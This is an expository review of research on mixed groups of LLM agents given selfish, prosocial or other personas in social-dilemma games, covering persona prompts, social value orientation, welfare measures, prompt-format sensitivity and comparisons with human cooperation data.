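# Mixed populations of selfish and cooperative language-model agents, and how well their groups cooperate

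## The games, the personas and the measures of group success

Researchers study mixed populations of language-model agents by forming groups whose members have different instructions about whose interests to serve. Each group plays a game in which cooperation benefits the group but not the individual, and the researchers record how well the group does. An agent in these experiments is a language model that a program repeatedly prompts for decisions. Its persona is the character, trait or value orientation that the researcher writes into its prompt, and a group's composition is the share of each persona in it.

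In a simple case, five agents share a lake. Every month each agent chooses how many tons of fish to catch, and the remaining fish then breed. Three of the agents have only the rules of the fishery in their prompts. The other two are also told to maximise their own profit and ignore how the others fare. The selfish share of a group is the fraction of its agents instructed to put their own payoff first, which here is two in five. This share does not determine how the agents will fish. A selfish agent may fish lightly because an empty lake leaves nothing to catch next month, and an agent with neutral instructions may empty the lake because it miscalculates.

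The lake is a social dilemma because each member gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built it in *Cooperate or Collapse* as one scenario of GovSim, their simulation of shared resources. They also tried adding a single selfish newcomer to a settled group of four. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents run the same kind of fishery but can also fine one another, move resources between members or expel someone.

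### How an agent gets a persona and plays a round

A persona prompt is text that accompanies the rules of the game, and it doesn't change the model itself. It can be very short. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described a game and told the model to design a strategy for it, changing only the adjective for the strategy, such as "selfish". They used four adjectives for a Selfish attitude (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested, selfish) and four for a Collective one (altruistic, benevolent, collective, prosocial), so that no result would depend on the connotations of one word.

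Other persona prompts are much longer. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave a leader to groups of agents fishing a lake. In the leader's prompt, they explained the social value orientation (SVO) scale, defined its four types, assigned one to the leader ("SVO angle: 25.10 degrees. Your SVO category is: prosocial") and forbade the leader to reveal it. The ordinary fishers had neutral prompts.

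Prompts can also vary the role the model is given. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) told a model in some runs that it was a participant in an experiment, and in others that it was an expert predicting what a participant would choose. A few researchers steer the model's personality during play without using the prompt. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) used contrasting prompts to find an internal direction for each personality trait, then strengthened or weakened that direction while the model played.

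Once the agents have their personas, a program runs the game as a loop:

1. It sends each agent a prompt with the persona, the rules and what happened so far.
2. Each agent returns an action.
3. The program works out everyone's payoff from all the actions together.
4. It writes the result into the next prompt and starts again.

The fourth step matters because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the program supplies it. An agent's only record of the others' behaviour is what the researcher chose to include. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), where agents sit on a network, the prompt lists the neighbours' last choices and payoffs. In GovSim, the agents submit their catches privately, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. Willis and colleagues disclose only how many opponents cooperated in the previous round, so an agent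 can respond to the group but cannot single out a free-rider.

In the experiments by Willis and colleagues, the models wrote a strategy in plain language once, then translated it into computer code, and the code played all the rounds. This makes it practical to simulate groups of hundreds, but it also means that the persona affects only how the strategy is written. The code can react to what others do, but no model revises the strategy during the game.

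### The payoff rules

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (*C*) or defect (*D*) in each round. Suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 (the "temptation") and the cooperator scores 0 (the "sucker's payoff"). In a single round, a player does better by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Any four payoffs ranked in the same order make a prisoner's dilemma. For the repeated game, theorists usually also require that two rounds of mutual cooperation give a player more than one temptation plus one sucker's payoff, so that taking turns exploiting each other is no better than steady cooperation.

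The notation of Willis and colleagues covers the three standard games for larger groups. There are *n* players and *r* rounds. Player *i* takes action $a_i$ and earns $\pi_i$, and $n_c$ players cooperate in the round. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its attached condition holds and 0 otherwise. The parameter *k* has a different meaning in each game. The examples below all have five players, three cooperators and two defectors, with parameters set by the rules that Willis and colleagues used.

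**Public goods game.** Each player has one unit per round and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by *k* and divides them equally among all members, including those who gave nothing:

$$\pi_i(a_i, n_c) = \mathbf{1}_{a_i = D} + \frac{k}{n}\, n_c$$

With *k* = 2, three contributions of one unit each become six units, or 1.2 for each of the five players. The contributors end the round with 1.2, and the free-riders, who also kept their own unit, end with 2.2. Everyone would have 2 if all five contributed and 1 if nobody did. A contributor gets back only 0.4 of the unit they put in, so a player always ends up with more by keeping it. The dilemma exists whenever *k* lies between 1 and *n*, the number of players.

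**Collective-risk dilemma.** Here the group earns a benefit *k*, or equivalently avoids a loss, only if at least *m* members contribute:

$$\pi_i(a_i, n_c) = \mathbf{1}_{a_i = D} + k \cdot \mathbf{1}_{n_c \ge m}$$

Willis and colleagues set *k* = 2 and *m* at half the group, rounded up, which is three here. Three contributors are just enough, so they get 2 each and the two free-riders get 3 each. If one of the three drops out, the remaining contributors get 0 and everyone else gets 1. A fourth contributor would lose a unit without benefiting anyone else, so the best outcome for this group has two free-riders.

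**Common-pool resource game.** Members harvest a shared stock $S_t$ that regrows and can run out. Cooperating means taking a small share and defecting means taking double:

$$\pi_i^t = \frac{S_t}{2n}\left(1 + \mathbf{1}_{a_i^t = D}\right)$$

The stock left after the harvest is $S'_t = S_t n_c^t / 2n$, and it regrows to

$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(S'_t + 2S'_t\left(1 - \frac{S'_t}{k}\right),\; k\right)$$

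where *k* is now the most the resource can hold, set at 4*n*. Five players start with a stock of 20. The three restrained players take 2 each and the two greedy ones take 4 each, which leaves 6, and these regrow to 14.4. In the second round the same choices earn only 1.44 and 2.88. If the players never change, the stock shrinks by at least a tenth every round and heads for zero. Five restrained players would leave 10, which regrow to the full 20, while five greedy ones would finish the resource in the first round.

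The lake games belong to this last family, with some differences that affect what an agent can work out. Agents in GovSim can choose any number of tons rather than one of two levels. Faulkner and colleagues drew the monthly growth at random, anywhere from no growth to a tripling. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld the payoff rule, so their agents had to infer from results what they would lose by fishing hard.

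### Selfish, competitive and other personas

"Selfish" and "altruistic" are loose words, and many researchers replace them with social value orientation (SVO), a measure of how much weight someone puts on others' payoffs relative to their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, designed the questionnaire that most of this work draws on. A person makes six choices, each along a line of possible splits of money between themselves and a stranger. With $\bar{A}_s$ the average amount the person keeps and $\bar{A}_o$ the average amount they give, the score is an angle:

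$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{A}_o - 50}{\bar{A}_s - 50}\right)$$

Someone who on average keeps 85 and gives 70 scores arctan(20/35), about 30 degrees, and counts as prosocial. The six lines connect four points, one for each idealised type.

| Type | Angle | Ideal split (self, other) | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | 50, 100 | as much as possible for the other |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 85, 85 | a high joint total, or equal shares |
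| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | 100, 50 | as much as possible for oneself |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | 85, 15 | the largest lead over the other |

The last two rows, individualists and competitors, are easy to confuse because both types look selfish. An individualist prefers 100 units for themselves and 50 for the other player, while a competitor prefers 85 and 15, giving up 15 units to widen the lead from 50 to 70.

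Selfish and competitive players make the same choice in the public goods game, because keeping one's unit both earns more and puts one further ahead. In the collective-risk dilemma, the difference between them can decide whether the group succeeds. Suppose two of the other four players contribute, so that the fifth player's unit would meet the threshold. If the fifth player contributes, that player earns 2 and the others average 2.5. If the fifth player holds back, that player earns 1 and the others average 0.5. A selfish player contributes to earn more, while a competitive player lets the group fail in order to finish half a unit ahead instead of half a unit behind. None of the four Selfish words that Willis and colleagues used implies wanting to be ahead of others, so their selfish agents correspond to the individualistic row.

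Competitors are rare among people. Murphy and colleagues tested 56 people at a European university and classed about 59 per cent as prosocial, 35 per cent as individualistic and only a few per cent as competitive. An experimenter who gives a quarter of the agents a competitive persona therefore creates a much more competitive population than the one the scale came from.

The type names are more consistent across papers than the angles, and an angle taken from a questionnaire needs some care when used in a prompt. The odd boundaries in the table come from the questionnaire's six lines, which do not cover the whole circle evenly. On this questionnaire, a perfectly consistent altruist scores 61.39 degrees and a perfectly consistent competitor −16.26. Faulkner and colleagues nevertheless drew altruistic leaders from angles up to 90 degrees and competitive ones from angles as low as −45. *Social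 Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) trained mixed populations of game-playing neural networks without any language model. It put the selfish agent at 0 degrees, the prosocial one at 45 and the altruistic one at 90, and left competitors out.

Because a group has more than one "other", McKee and colleagues use the average reward of all the other members. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), which puts SVO prompts into a collective-risk game, does the same. An agent's orientation can also change during a simulation. In *Beyond Self-Interest*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recalculate each agent's angle as the simulation proceeds and nudge the agent back when its angle moves too far from its assigned type.

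Three other schemes describe an agent's general character and leave the model to infer what it implies for payoffs. Big Five personas, as in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), set an agent's openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. MBTI-style personas, as in *NetworkGames* (2025), assign one of sixteen types based on four either-or distinctions, such as thinking versus feeling. Schwartz-value personas, as in *Human Values Matter* (2026), tell the agent to prioritise one of ten basic values, such as benevolence or power.

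### Measuring how well the group did

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the fraction of all choices that are *C*. For games in which agents choose a quantity, Piatti and colleagues measure the share of catches that exceed a sustainable limit.

Cooperation is only a means, though, and most of the questions about mixed groups concern welfare. Willis and colleagues add up all players' payoffs over all rounds to get a total *U*, then rescale it:

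$$\widetilde{U} = \frac{U - U_{\min}}{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}$$

This is welfare efficiency, which is 0 for the worst total the game allows and 1 for the best. In the public goods round above, the five players earned 8 in total, against a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 10, so their efficiency was 0.6. Three of the five cooperated, so the cooperation rate was also 0.6. The two measures are always equal in this game because each contribution adds the same amount to the total.

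In the collective-risk dilemma, welfare efficiency can fall as more agents contribute. In a group of five, it is 0 with two contributors, 1 with three and 0.78 with five. If nobody contributes, it is 0.22, because no one has wasted a unit. In large groups where nobody contributes, it is about 0.25. A welfare efficiency of about 0.2 in this game can therefore mean that almost nobody contributed.

The lake studies define "efficiency" differently. Piatti and colleagues divide the total catch by the best sustainable catch over the full twelve months, so a group that empties the lake in the first month still scores 16.7 per cent. Gupta and colleagues also use a ratio to the best sustainable harvest, but theirs can rise above 1 when agents overfish.

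Survival time is the number of rounds before the resource collapses. Gupta and colleagues also end the count when the first agent starves. Their agents consume a fixed amount every round, and an agent that keeps harvesting less than that eventually starves, so their measure penalises excessive restraint.

Inequality usually takes the form of the Gini coefficient, which compares every pair of members' total payoffs. Piatti and colleagues subtract it from 1, so that 1 means perfect equality:

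$$e = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2n \sum_i R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is member *i*'s total. The public goods round with two free-riders scores 0.85. A round in which everybody free-rides scores a perfect 1, at the lowest welfare the game allows.

In Faulkner and colleagues' experiments, which groups did best depends on whether success is measured by survival or total catch. They ran lake groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents for up to six cycles, with prompts that permitted deception. Every group under a permanent altruistic leader kept its fish to the end, while every group under a permanent competitive leader emptied the lake in the first cycle. These are the best and worst possible survival results, but the average total catches were similar, at 102.9 tons for the altruist's groups and 100.0 for the competitor's. The altruist's groups survived by fishing very little, about 17 tons a cycle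 from a lake that holds 100. Groups under a prosocial leader caught far more, 165.7 tons, even though three in ten of them did not last the six cycles.

### Mixed groups of people

Researchers studied the mix of selfish and cooperative people in groups long before anyone gave personas to language models. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked participants in a public goods game how much they would contribute depending on what the others contributed. About a third would contribute nothing regardless of what the others did. Half were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, later experiments replicated these findings.

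Such a mixture can explain why contributions in laboratory games often start fairly high and then fall. Suppose a group has two free-riders, who give nothing, and three conditional cooperators, who each match the average contribution of the other four players in the previous round. If the three cooperators begin by giving 10 each, each sees an average of 5 among the others and gives 5 in the next round, then 2.5, then 1.25. Contributions halve every round even though no player changes strategy.

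Contributions can decline even without free-riders. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) trace the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people are willing to follow others' contributions but prefer to give somewhat less, and the average falls if everyone does this.

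## Whether a persona prompt produces a distinct kind of player

A population is mixed only if its personas behave differently. If agents with selfish prompts played just like agents with altruistic ones, changing the share of selfish agents would not affect cooperation, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that selfishness doesn't matter when the prompt had failed to produce it. An experimenter could also credit the personas with a difference in play that may have arisen because the agents ran on different models, or because one prompt was written as a paragraph and the other as a table.

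### Strategies written under two instructions

Willis and colleagues tested their Collective and Selfish personas before mixing them. They asked the model to describe a strategy that would cope with a wide range of opponents, then to turn that description into code. If the code crashed, the model rewrote it from the same description. They kept code that ran but was poorly reasoned, because poor reasoning is part of how a model behaves. For each combination of model, attitude and game, they collected 512 strategies, 128 for each of the four adjectives, for a total of 9,216.

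Because the strategies are code, the researchers could check how each one responds to everything its opponents might do. They used a four-player game of seven rounds. A player has three opponents and sees only how many of them cooperated, so each round has four possible results: 0, 1, 2 or 3. Before the first move there is one (empty) history, before the second there are 4, before the third 16, and so on:

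$$\sum_{r=0}^{6} 4^r = 5461$$

Some strategies randomise, so the researchers ran each one 30 times on every possible history and recorded how often it cooperated. These 5,461 cooperation rates are the strategy's behavioural fingerprint. Two strategies with the same fingerprint play the same way against any set of opponents, even if the model described the strategies differently.

To see whether the two instructions produce different players, Willis and colleagues averaged the fingerprints in each set and measured the standardised distance between the averages:

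$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}}_C - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_S \rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_C$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_S$ are the average Collective and Selfish fingerprints. The denominator is the typical distance of a strategy from the average of its own set, computed from the pooled covariance $\Sigma$. At Δ = 1, the gap between the two personas is as large as the usual spread within one of them.

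| Game | Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collective cooperation | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| | Selfish cooperation | 8% | 14% | 9% |
| | Δ | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Collective risk | Collective cooperation | 79% | 70% | 91% |
| | Selfish cooperation | 19% | 22% | 24% |
| | Δ | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Common pool | Collective cooperation | 51% | 33% | 67% |
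| | Selfish cooperation | 28% | 12% | 15% |
| | Δ | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The Collective strategies cooperate more than the Selfish ones in all nine comparisons, so the instruction works, but how well depends on the model and the game. Gemini's Collective strategies cooperate in only 39% of public-goods histories, against 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. In the common-pool game, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperate in 33% of histories, hardly more than Claude's Selfish strategies at 28%.

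Two strategies from the public goods game show what the personas look like in code. The one closest to Claude's Collective average came from the word "altruistic". It cooperates in the first round and whenever at least two of its three opponents cooperated in the previous round. If only one did, it cooperates 70% of the time, and if none did, 25% of the time. The one closest to Claude's Selfish average came from "individualistic". It defects in the first two rounds and the last. In the other rounds, it cooperates half the time if all three opponents have cooperated, a quarter of the time if two have, and never if fewer have. Both strategies respond to what the others do, but the selfish one requires much more cooperation from them and still often defects.

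The percentages in the table give every history equal weight, including histories that would rarely occur, so they do not predict how often these agents would cooperate in a real group. On average, Gemini's Collective strategies most resemble a strict rule that cooperates in the first round and then only if all three opponents cooperated in the last round. Those of Claude and GPT are closer to a lenient rule that requires only one cooperating opponent. The strict rule cooperates in about a quarter of all histories and the lenient rule in about three quarters, yet four players who all use the strict rule would cooperate in every round. If one of the four always defects, however, three strict players stop cooperating for good, while three lenient players keep cooperating.

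The last round also heavily influences these averages, because three quarters of the histories (4,096 of 5,461) lead up to the seventh and final move. Nearly all Selfish strategies defect there, since no later round remains in which anyone could reward them for cooperating. So the table shows only a small difference between Gemini's Selfish strategies and the other models' in the public goods game, even though Gemini's cooperate far more in every earlier round.

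In the common-pool game, Δ is below 1 for Claude and Gemini, so each model's two personas differ less from each other than strategies within a persona typically differ from that persona's average. Willis and colleagues inspected the code and found that the strategies in this game depend mostly on how much of the resource is left. In the later rounds, Claude's Selfish strategies cooperate more than its Collective ones, probably because the Selfish strategies have run the stock down and need it to recover.

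The choice of adjective also affects the strategies. The researchers compared each word's strategies with those from the other three words for the same attitude and with those from words for the opposite attitude. Every word's strategies were closer to those for its own attitude, except that "collective" in the common-pool game produced strategies closer to the Selfish set for all three models. If an experimenter had used only that word for the cooperative persona, the selfish and cooperative agents would have differed much less than their labels suggest.

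### Personas kept in place by the software

An agent that makes a new decision at every step can drift away from its persona, while a strategy that the model has written as code cannot. ASVO (Autonomous Social Value-Oriented agents), a system by Lin and colleagues, recalculates each agent's social value orientation during the simulation and allows limited drift.

Each ASVO agent has eight desires, such as comfort, with a current level and an expected level on a scale from 0 to 10. After every step, the language model updates the agent's own levels and estimates those of the other agents. The system then computes a satisfaction score *S* for each side. This is the average gap between current and expected levels, with each gap limited to 4 points in either direction, plus a constant that keeps the score positive. The orientation is the angle

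$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{S_{\text{other}}}{S_{\text{self}}}\right)$$

An agent that has a score of 4 and estimates the others' score at 3 has an angle of about 37 degrees. The angle in the questionnaire by Murphy and colleagues depends instead on how someone divides money. An ASVO agent whose companions happen to be content gets a high angle even if it did nothing for them. Both of the ASVO agent's scores are positive, so its angle is always between 0 and 90 degrees, while the questionnaire gives competitors negative angles.

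The system steers the agent back towards its type at several points. If an update to the agent's desires does not fit its type, the model has to reconsider it. If the angle leaves the assigned range, the system adds guidance to the next prompt, for example that the agent should also consider itself. Finally, the model proposes several actions and predicts the angle each would produce. Of the actions that keep the angle within range, the agent takes the one that best satisfies its own desires.

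Lin and colleagues report that all four types stayed within their ranges throughout a six-step simulation. This was partly because the software corrects agents that stray and rules out actions that would make them stray. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long a persona prompt's effect would last without these controls.

The agents' actions are more informative. In simulated school settings, the researchers counted an action as cooperative if it helped others reach their goals and competitive if it got in their way. Altruistic and prosocial agents generally cooperated more than individualistic and competitive ones, but cooperation also depended heavily on the setting. The share of cooperative actions among altruistic agents rose from 15% in a two-person dormitory to 56% in a class election. Among prosocial agents it rose only from 22% to 28%, so the altruists cooperated less than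 the prosocial agents in the dormitory.

Every agent in a given run of this comparison had the same persona. The altruists' rate was therefore measured only among other altruists, and it combines an agent's own disposition with its response to similar companions. If agents reciprocate, a small difference in disposition can grow into a large difference between whole groups. The comparison cannot show how an altruist would act among competitors, which an experimenter with a mixed population needs to know.

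### The same persona on different models

If all the altruists in a mixed population run on one base model and all the selfish agents on another, nobody can tell whether the persona or the model causes a difference in behaviour. Running every persona on every model separates the two effects.

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested twenty personas on four small open models. Split or Steal is a prisoner's dilemma in which players talk before each choice. The personas were short biographies, including a man who is "charming but always profit focused" and a woman who refuses to believe ill of anyone. Each agent played 15 rounds in Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini, which had a fixed prompt.

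Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral, split in every round of most sessions, although the personas included five self-interested characters and several anxious or vengeful ones. The two Gemma models varied their play much more. Changing the share of selfish personas in a population of phi4 agents could therefore have little effect. The evidence on individual personas is more limited, because the 160 sessions include only one for each combination of persona, model and temperature (which controls how random the model's output is). Across all models, the personas that Leon and colleagues grouped as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently. The "analytical" group exploited the partner more often, but it contained only two personas.

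Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, put several models into the same population of agents, which wrote posts and comments on a simulated social network. Each persona came from a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five old posts. The researchers divided the personas among the models, ran the simulation, then rotated the assignments so that each persona ran on a different model in the next run. They did this 214 times with two, three or four models at once.

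They then asked how much of the variation in comments per post they could predict from an agent's model alone and how much from its persona alone.

| Models in the network | Explained by base model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small than when it ran on gpt-oss-20b. The personas did affect wording, since a simple classifier could identify the right one out of 43 from the text of a single post or comment in about a third of cases, against 2.3% by chance. It could identify the right model out of five in 92% of cases.

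The model's share may have grown partly because of which models took part. All the four-model runs included both gpt-oss-20b, the most popular model, and Magistral-Small, the least popular, while many of the smaller networks lacked one or both. The outcome measured was also popularity rather than cooperation, and none of these characters had instructions about whose interests to serve.

Willis and colleagues had each model write strategies for both personas, which allows a similar comparison for cooperation. Averaged over the three models, switching from Selfish to Collective raises cooperation by 48 percentage points in the public goods game, 58 in the collective-risk dilemma and 32 in the common-pool game. Switching models while keeping the Collective persona changes it by up to 29, 21 and 34 points respectively. A persona that bears directly on the choice to cooperate can therefore matter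 more than the model, as in the first two games, but in the common-pool game the two matter about equally.

Models also differ in how they respond to features of a game that should be irrelevant. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) varied the size of the payoffs and measured how often pairs of agents cooperated. The effect of scale depended mainly on the model, and this interaction accounted for several times as much variance as the average effect of scale across models. Without Grok 4.20 in the analysis, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, but the other four models still responded to scale differently from one another.

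### Layout, framing and memory

The way a prompt presents a persona can change how a model plays, even when the model and persona stay the same. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both copies had the persona of a strategic agent that aims to maximise its own payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table, tried to keep the meaning the same, and ran each version 30 times.

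With the paragraph, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of their choices. With the bullet list, they cooperated in 23.0%, and each agent earned about 1.5 points less per round.

In separate comparisons, the researchers kept the paragraph and changed how the prompt described the game or the past rounds. According to their earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one description of the game used the usual words "cooperate" and "defect". Another called the actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and a third presented cooperation as safer but vulnerable and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding. The record of past rounds was either a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The table below gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage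 points. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

For three of the four models, layout had by far the largest effect, as large as many of the differences researchers attribute to personas. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, for example, replacing a Selfish persona with a Collective one changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by 60 points. They put all their synonyms in the same template, so the experiment does not test the effect of layout.

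A payoff maximiser may be right to cooperate often, since two agents who keep cooperating earn more than two who keep defecting. A partner who cooperates unconditionally is a better test of the persona, because defecting then always earns more points (5 instead of 3) and brings no retaliation. In the earlier paper, Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play against such a partner. Agents with the tabular persona earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. That is the largest gap the payoffs allow, so the tabular agents must have defected in essentially every round and the paragraph agents in essentially none, despite their instructions to maximise their payoff.

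The effect of layout can also grow when agents play each other. Ye and colleagues tested replacing the paragraph with the bullet list against four fixed opponents, which always cooperate, always defect, play at random or copy the agent's last move (Tit-for-Tat). For GPT-5.2, the change shifted cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against these opponents and by 75.2 points when two copies played each other. The effect also grew by 46.2 points for Claude and 28.7 for Gemini, but shrank by 8.8 for DeepSeek. Where it grew, the likely reason is that two copies can react to each other's defections, while three of the four fixed opponents play the same way whatever the agent does. A persona that looks only slightly less cooperative against fixed opponents may therefore produce a much less cooperative group.

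Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a simulation before drawing conclusions from it. They distinguish changes to the simulated situation, such as the composition of the population, from changes to how the prompt presents it, such as layout or the order of instructions. A result may legitimately depend on composition, but if it disappears when a paragraph of the prompt is turned into a list, researchers should report it as sensitive to implementation. For a mixed population, the audit means writing the selfish and altruistic personas in the same layout, then repeating the experiment with both in another layout and on other models.

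### Comparison with human players

Personas can differ reliably from one another and still play unlike people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared language models with participants in an earlier experiment, in which hundreds of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. The agents played on the same networks for the same payoffs. Their prompts called the two actions GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder to recognise.

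Nine open models produced very different levels of cooperation on a lattice, a regular grid on which each of 625 agents had four neighbours. The researchers continued with a version of Llama 4, the model closest to the human average. Cooperation among its agents fell in the early rounds and then settled, as it had among people. It averaged 29% on the lattice, compared with 37% for people. Some of the agreement between these averages comes from how the researchers chose the model.

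Individual agents were much more alike than individual people in how often they cooperated over the whole game. On the lattice, the standard deviation of players' cooperation rates was 0.170 for people and 0.069 for agents. The gap was wider when the researchers reshuffled the lattice connections every round, at 0.209 for people and 0.047 for agents. On a more irregular network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the figures were much closer, at 0.158 for people and 0.148 for agents. But some of the agents' variety there may come from their different positions, since they all ran on the same model.

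The agents also reached their averages by different rules from people's. A person's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line depended on whether that person had last cooperated or defected. The agents' responses were often steeper and not consistently linear. On the lattice, after an agent had defected, its response sloped in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some of the statistics closer to the human data, but the rules still differed.

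The researchers also tried three persona variants and found consistent results. The personas included background details, such as being a student or having a particular gender, but gave the agent no reason to care more or less about others. The results show that a backstory does not automatically create human variety, but leave open what a mixture of selfish and altruistic instructions would do.

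Models also often fail to reproduce how people respond to a change of partners. In the human data used by *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and only 28.5% when partners changed. This drop makes sense because a player who never meets the same partner again cannot reward or punish them. Most of the models did not show it, even though the researchers had told them about the arrangement. Several also cooperated more than people did throughout, and giving the actions neutral colour names did not remove the difference.

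These mismatches limit what we can learn about people from a mixed population of agents. Experimenters can add the missing variety by assigning personas, but then they are choosing how much variety there is. The personas would also need to respond to their neighbours as people do, and matching the average human cooperation rate is not evidence that they do.

### Whether personas supply interests

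In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) offer a more fundamental explanation for the lack of variety. Language models learn to predict text, and a predictor gains or loses nothing from the events it predicts. Cooperation is a problem only for parties whose interests can conflict. They argue that a model can therefore describe how a selfish person would behave, but has no interests that the game could affect, and that a prompt cannot give it any. They predict that diverse personas alone would not produce the free riders found in human groups.

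A pilot tested 540 agents on three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four requested materials from a shared store over eight periods. In one condition, the prompt described the payoffs, but they had no consequences. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, added its requests to it and lost 20 units per period, and the program removed any agent whose reserve ran out. To survive all eight periods, an agent had to request about 13.75 units per period, because it would lose 160 units in total and started with only 50. A third condition left out the explanation of what happened to the materials.

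Afterwards, each surviving agent stated how much it would request for ten levels of the others' average request. When no consequences followed, 92% of Claude agents, 100% of Llama agents and 95% of Nova agents said they would request less when others requested more. No agent in any condition was a free rider, whereas about a third of people were in the public goods experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr.

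However, the pilot cannot support the larger argument because its environment contained no social dilemma. The program granted every request in full, even when the store was nearly empty, and the store always refilled enough to prevent a collapse. No agent's request affected any other agent, so there was nothing to free-ride on. All agents in a condition also had identical prompts, so the pilot did not test whether varied personas would produce varied behaviour. Downes and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The absence of free riders could reflect the agents' lack of interests, but it could equally reflect the lack of a dilemma or of different personas.

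Some of the behaviour still fits the idea that the agents followed the familiar story in the prompt more closely than the actual rules. Claude agents with a reserve requested only 13.4 units on average, as if to protect a shared resource, so 13 of the 60 ran out of their reserve and were eliminated. Their restraint helped nobody. Llama and Nova agents, however, did respond to the reserve. When others requested little, Llama agents with a reserve asked for 12.1 units less than those without, and Nova agents for 8.8 less, which brought both close to what they needed to survive. Downes and colleagues note that simple arithmetic could explain this too, because only the agents with a reserve had a survival target to calculate.

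One objection is that people free-ride in laboratory games for trivial sums, so large stakes cannot be necessary. Downes and colleagues reply that people bring to the laboratory interests formed over a lifetime of competing for resources and guarding their reputations. The results of Willis and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis, because their Selfish strategies defected in 86% to 92% of public-goods histories. A prompt can therefore produce an agent that behaves much like a free rider. A defender could answer that such an agent only acts out a description of selfishness and, unlike someone with a stake in the outcome, would not adjust if the consequences changed. To test this, Downes and colleagues propose comparing ordinary models, models with lasting consequences during a game, and models trained on the consequences of their own actions. They expect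 only the last group to produce free riders, conditional cooperators and punishers in roughly human proportions.

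## How group welfare changes with the share of selfish agents

Selfish prompts lowered cooperation in every game that Willis and colleagues tested. The resulting loss in group welfare depends on the payoff rules and on how the other members react. Starting with players who do not react isolates the effect of the rules.

### Groups whose members never change their behaviour

Suppose that every cooperative player always cooperates and every selfish player always defects. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, the free-riders keep one unit each and the group doubles every contributed unit. With $n$ players and $n_c$ contributors, the total for a round is

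$$U = (n - n_c) + 2n_c = n + n_c$$

The worst possible total is $n$ and the best is $2n$, so welfare efficiency is

$$\widetilde{U} = \frac{(n + n_c) - n}{2n - n} = \frac{n_c}{n}$$

Group welfare falls linearly as the share of selfish agents rises. In a group of four, each selfish player lowers welfare by a quarter of the achievable gain, whatever the other three do.

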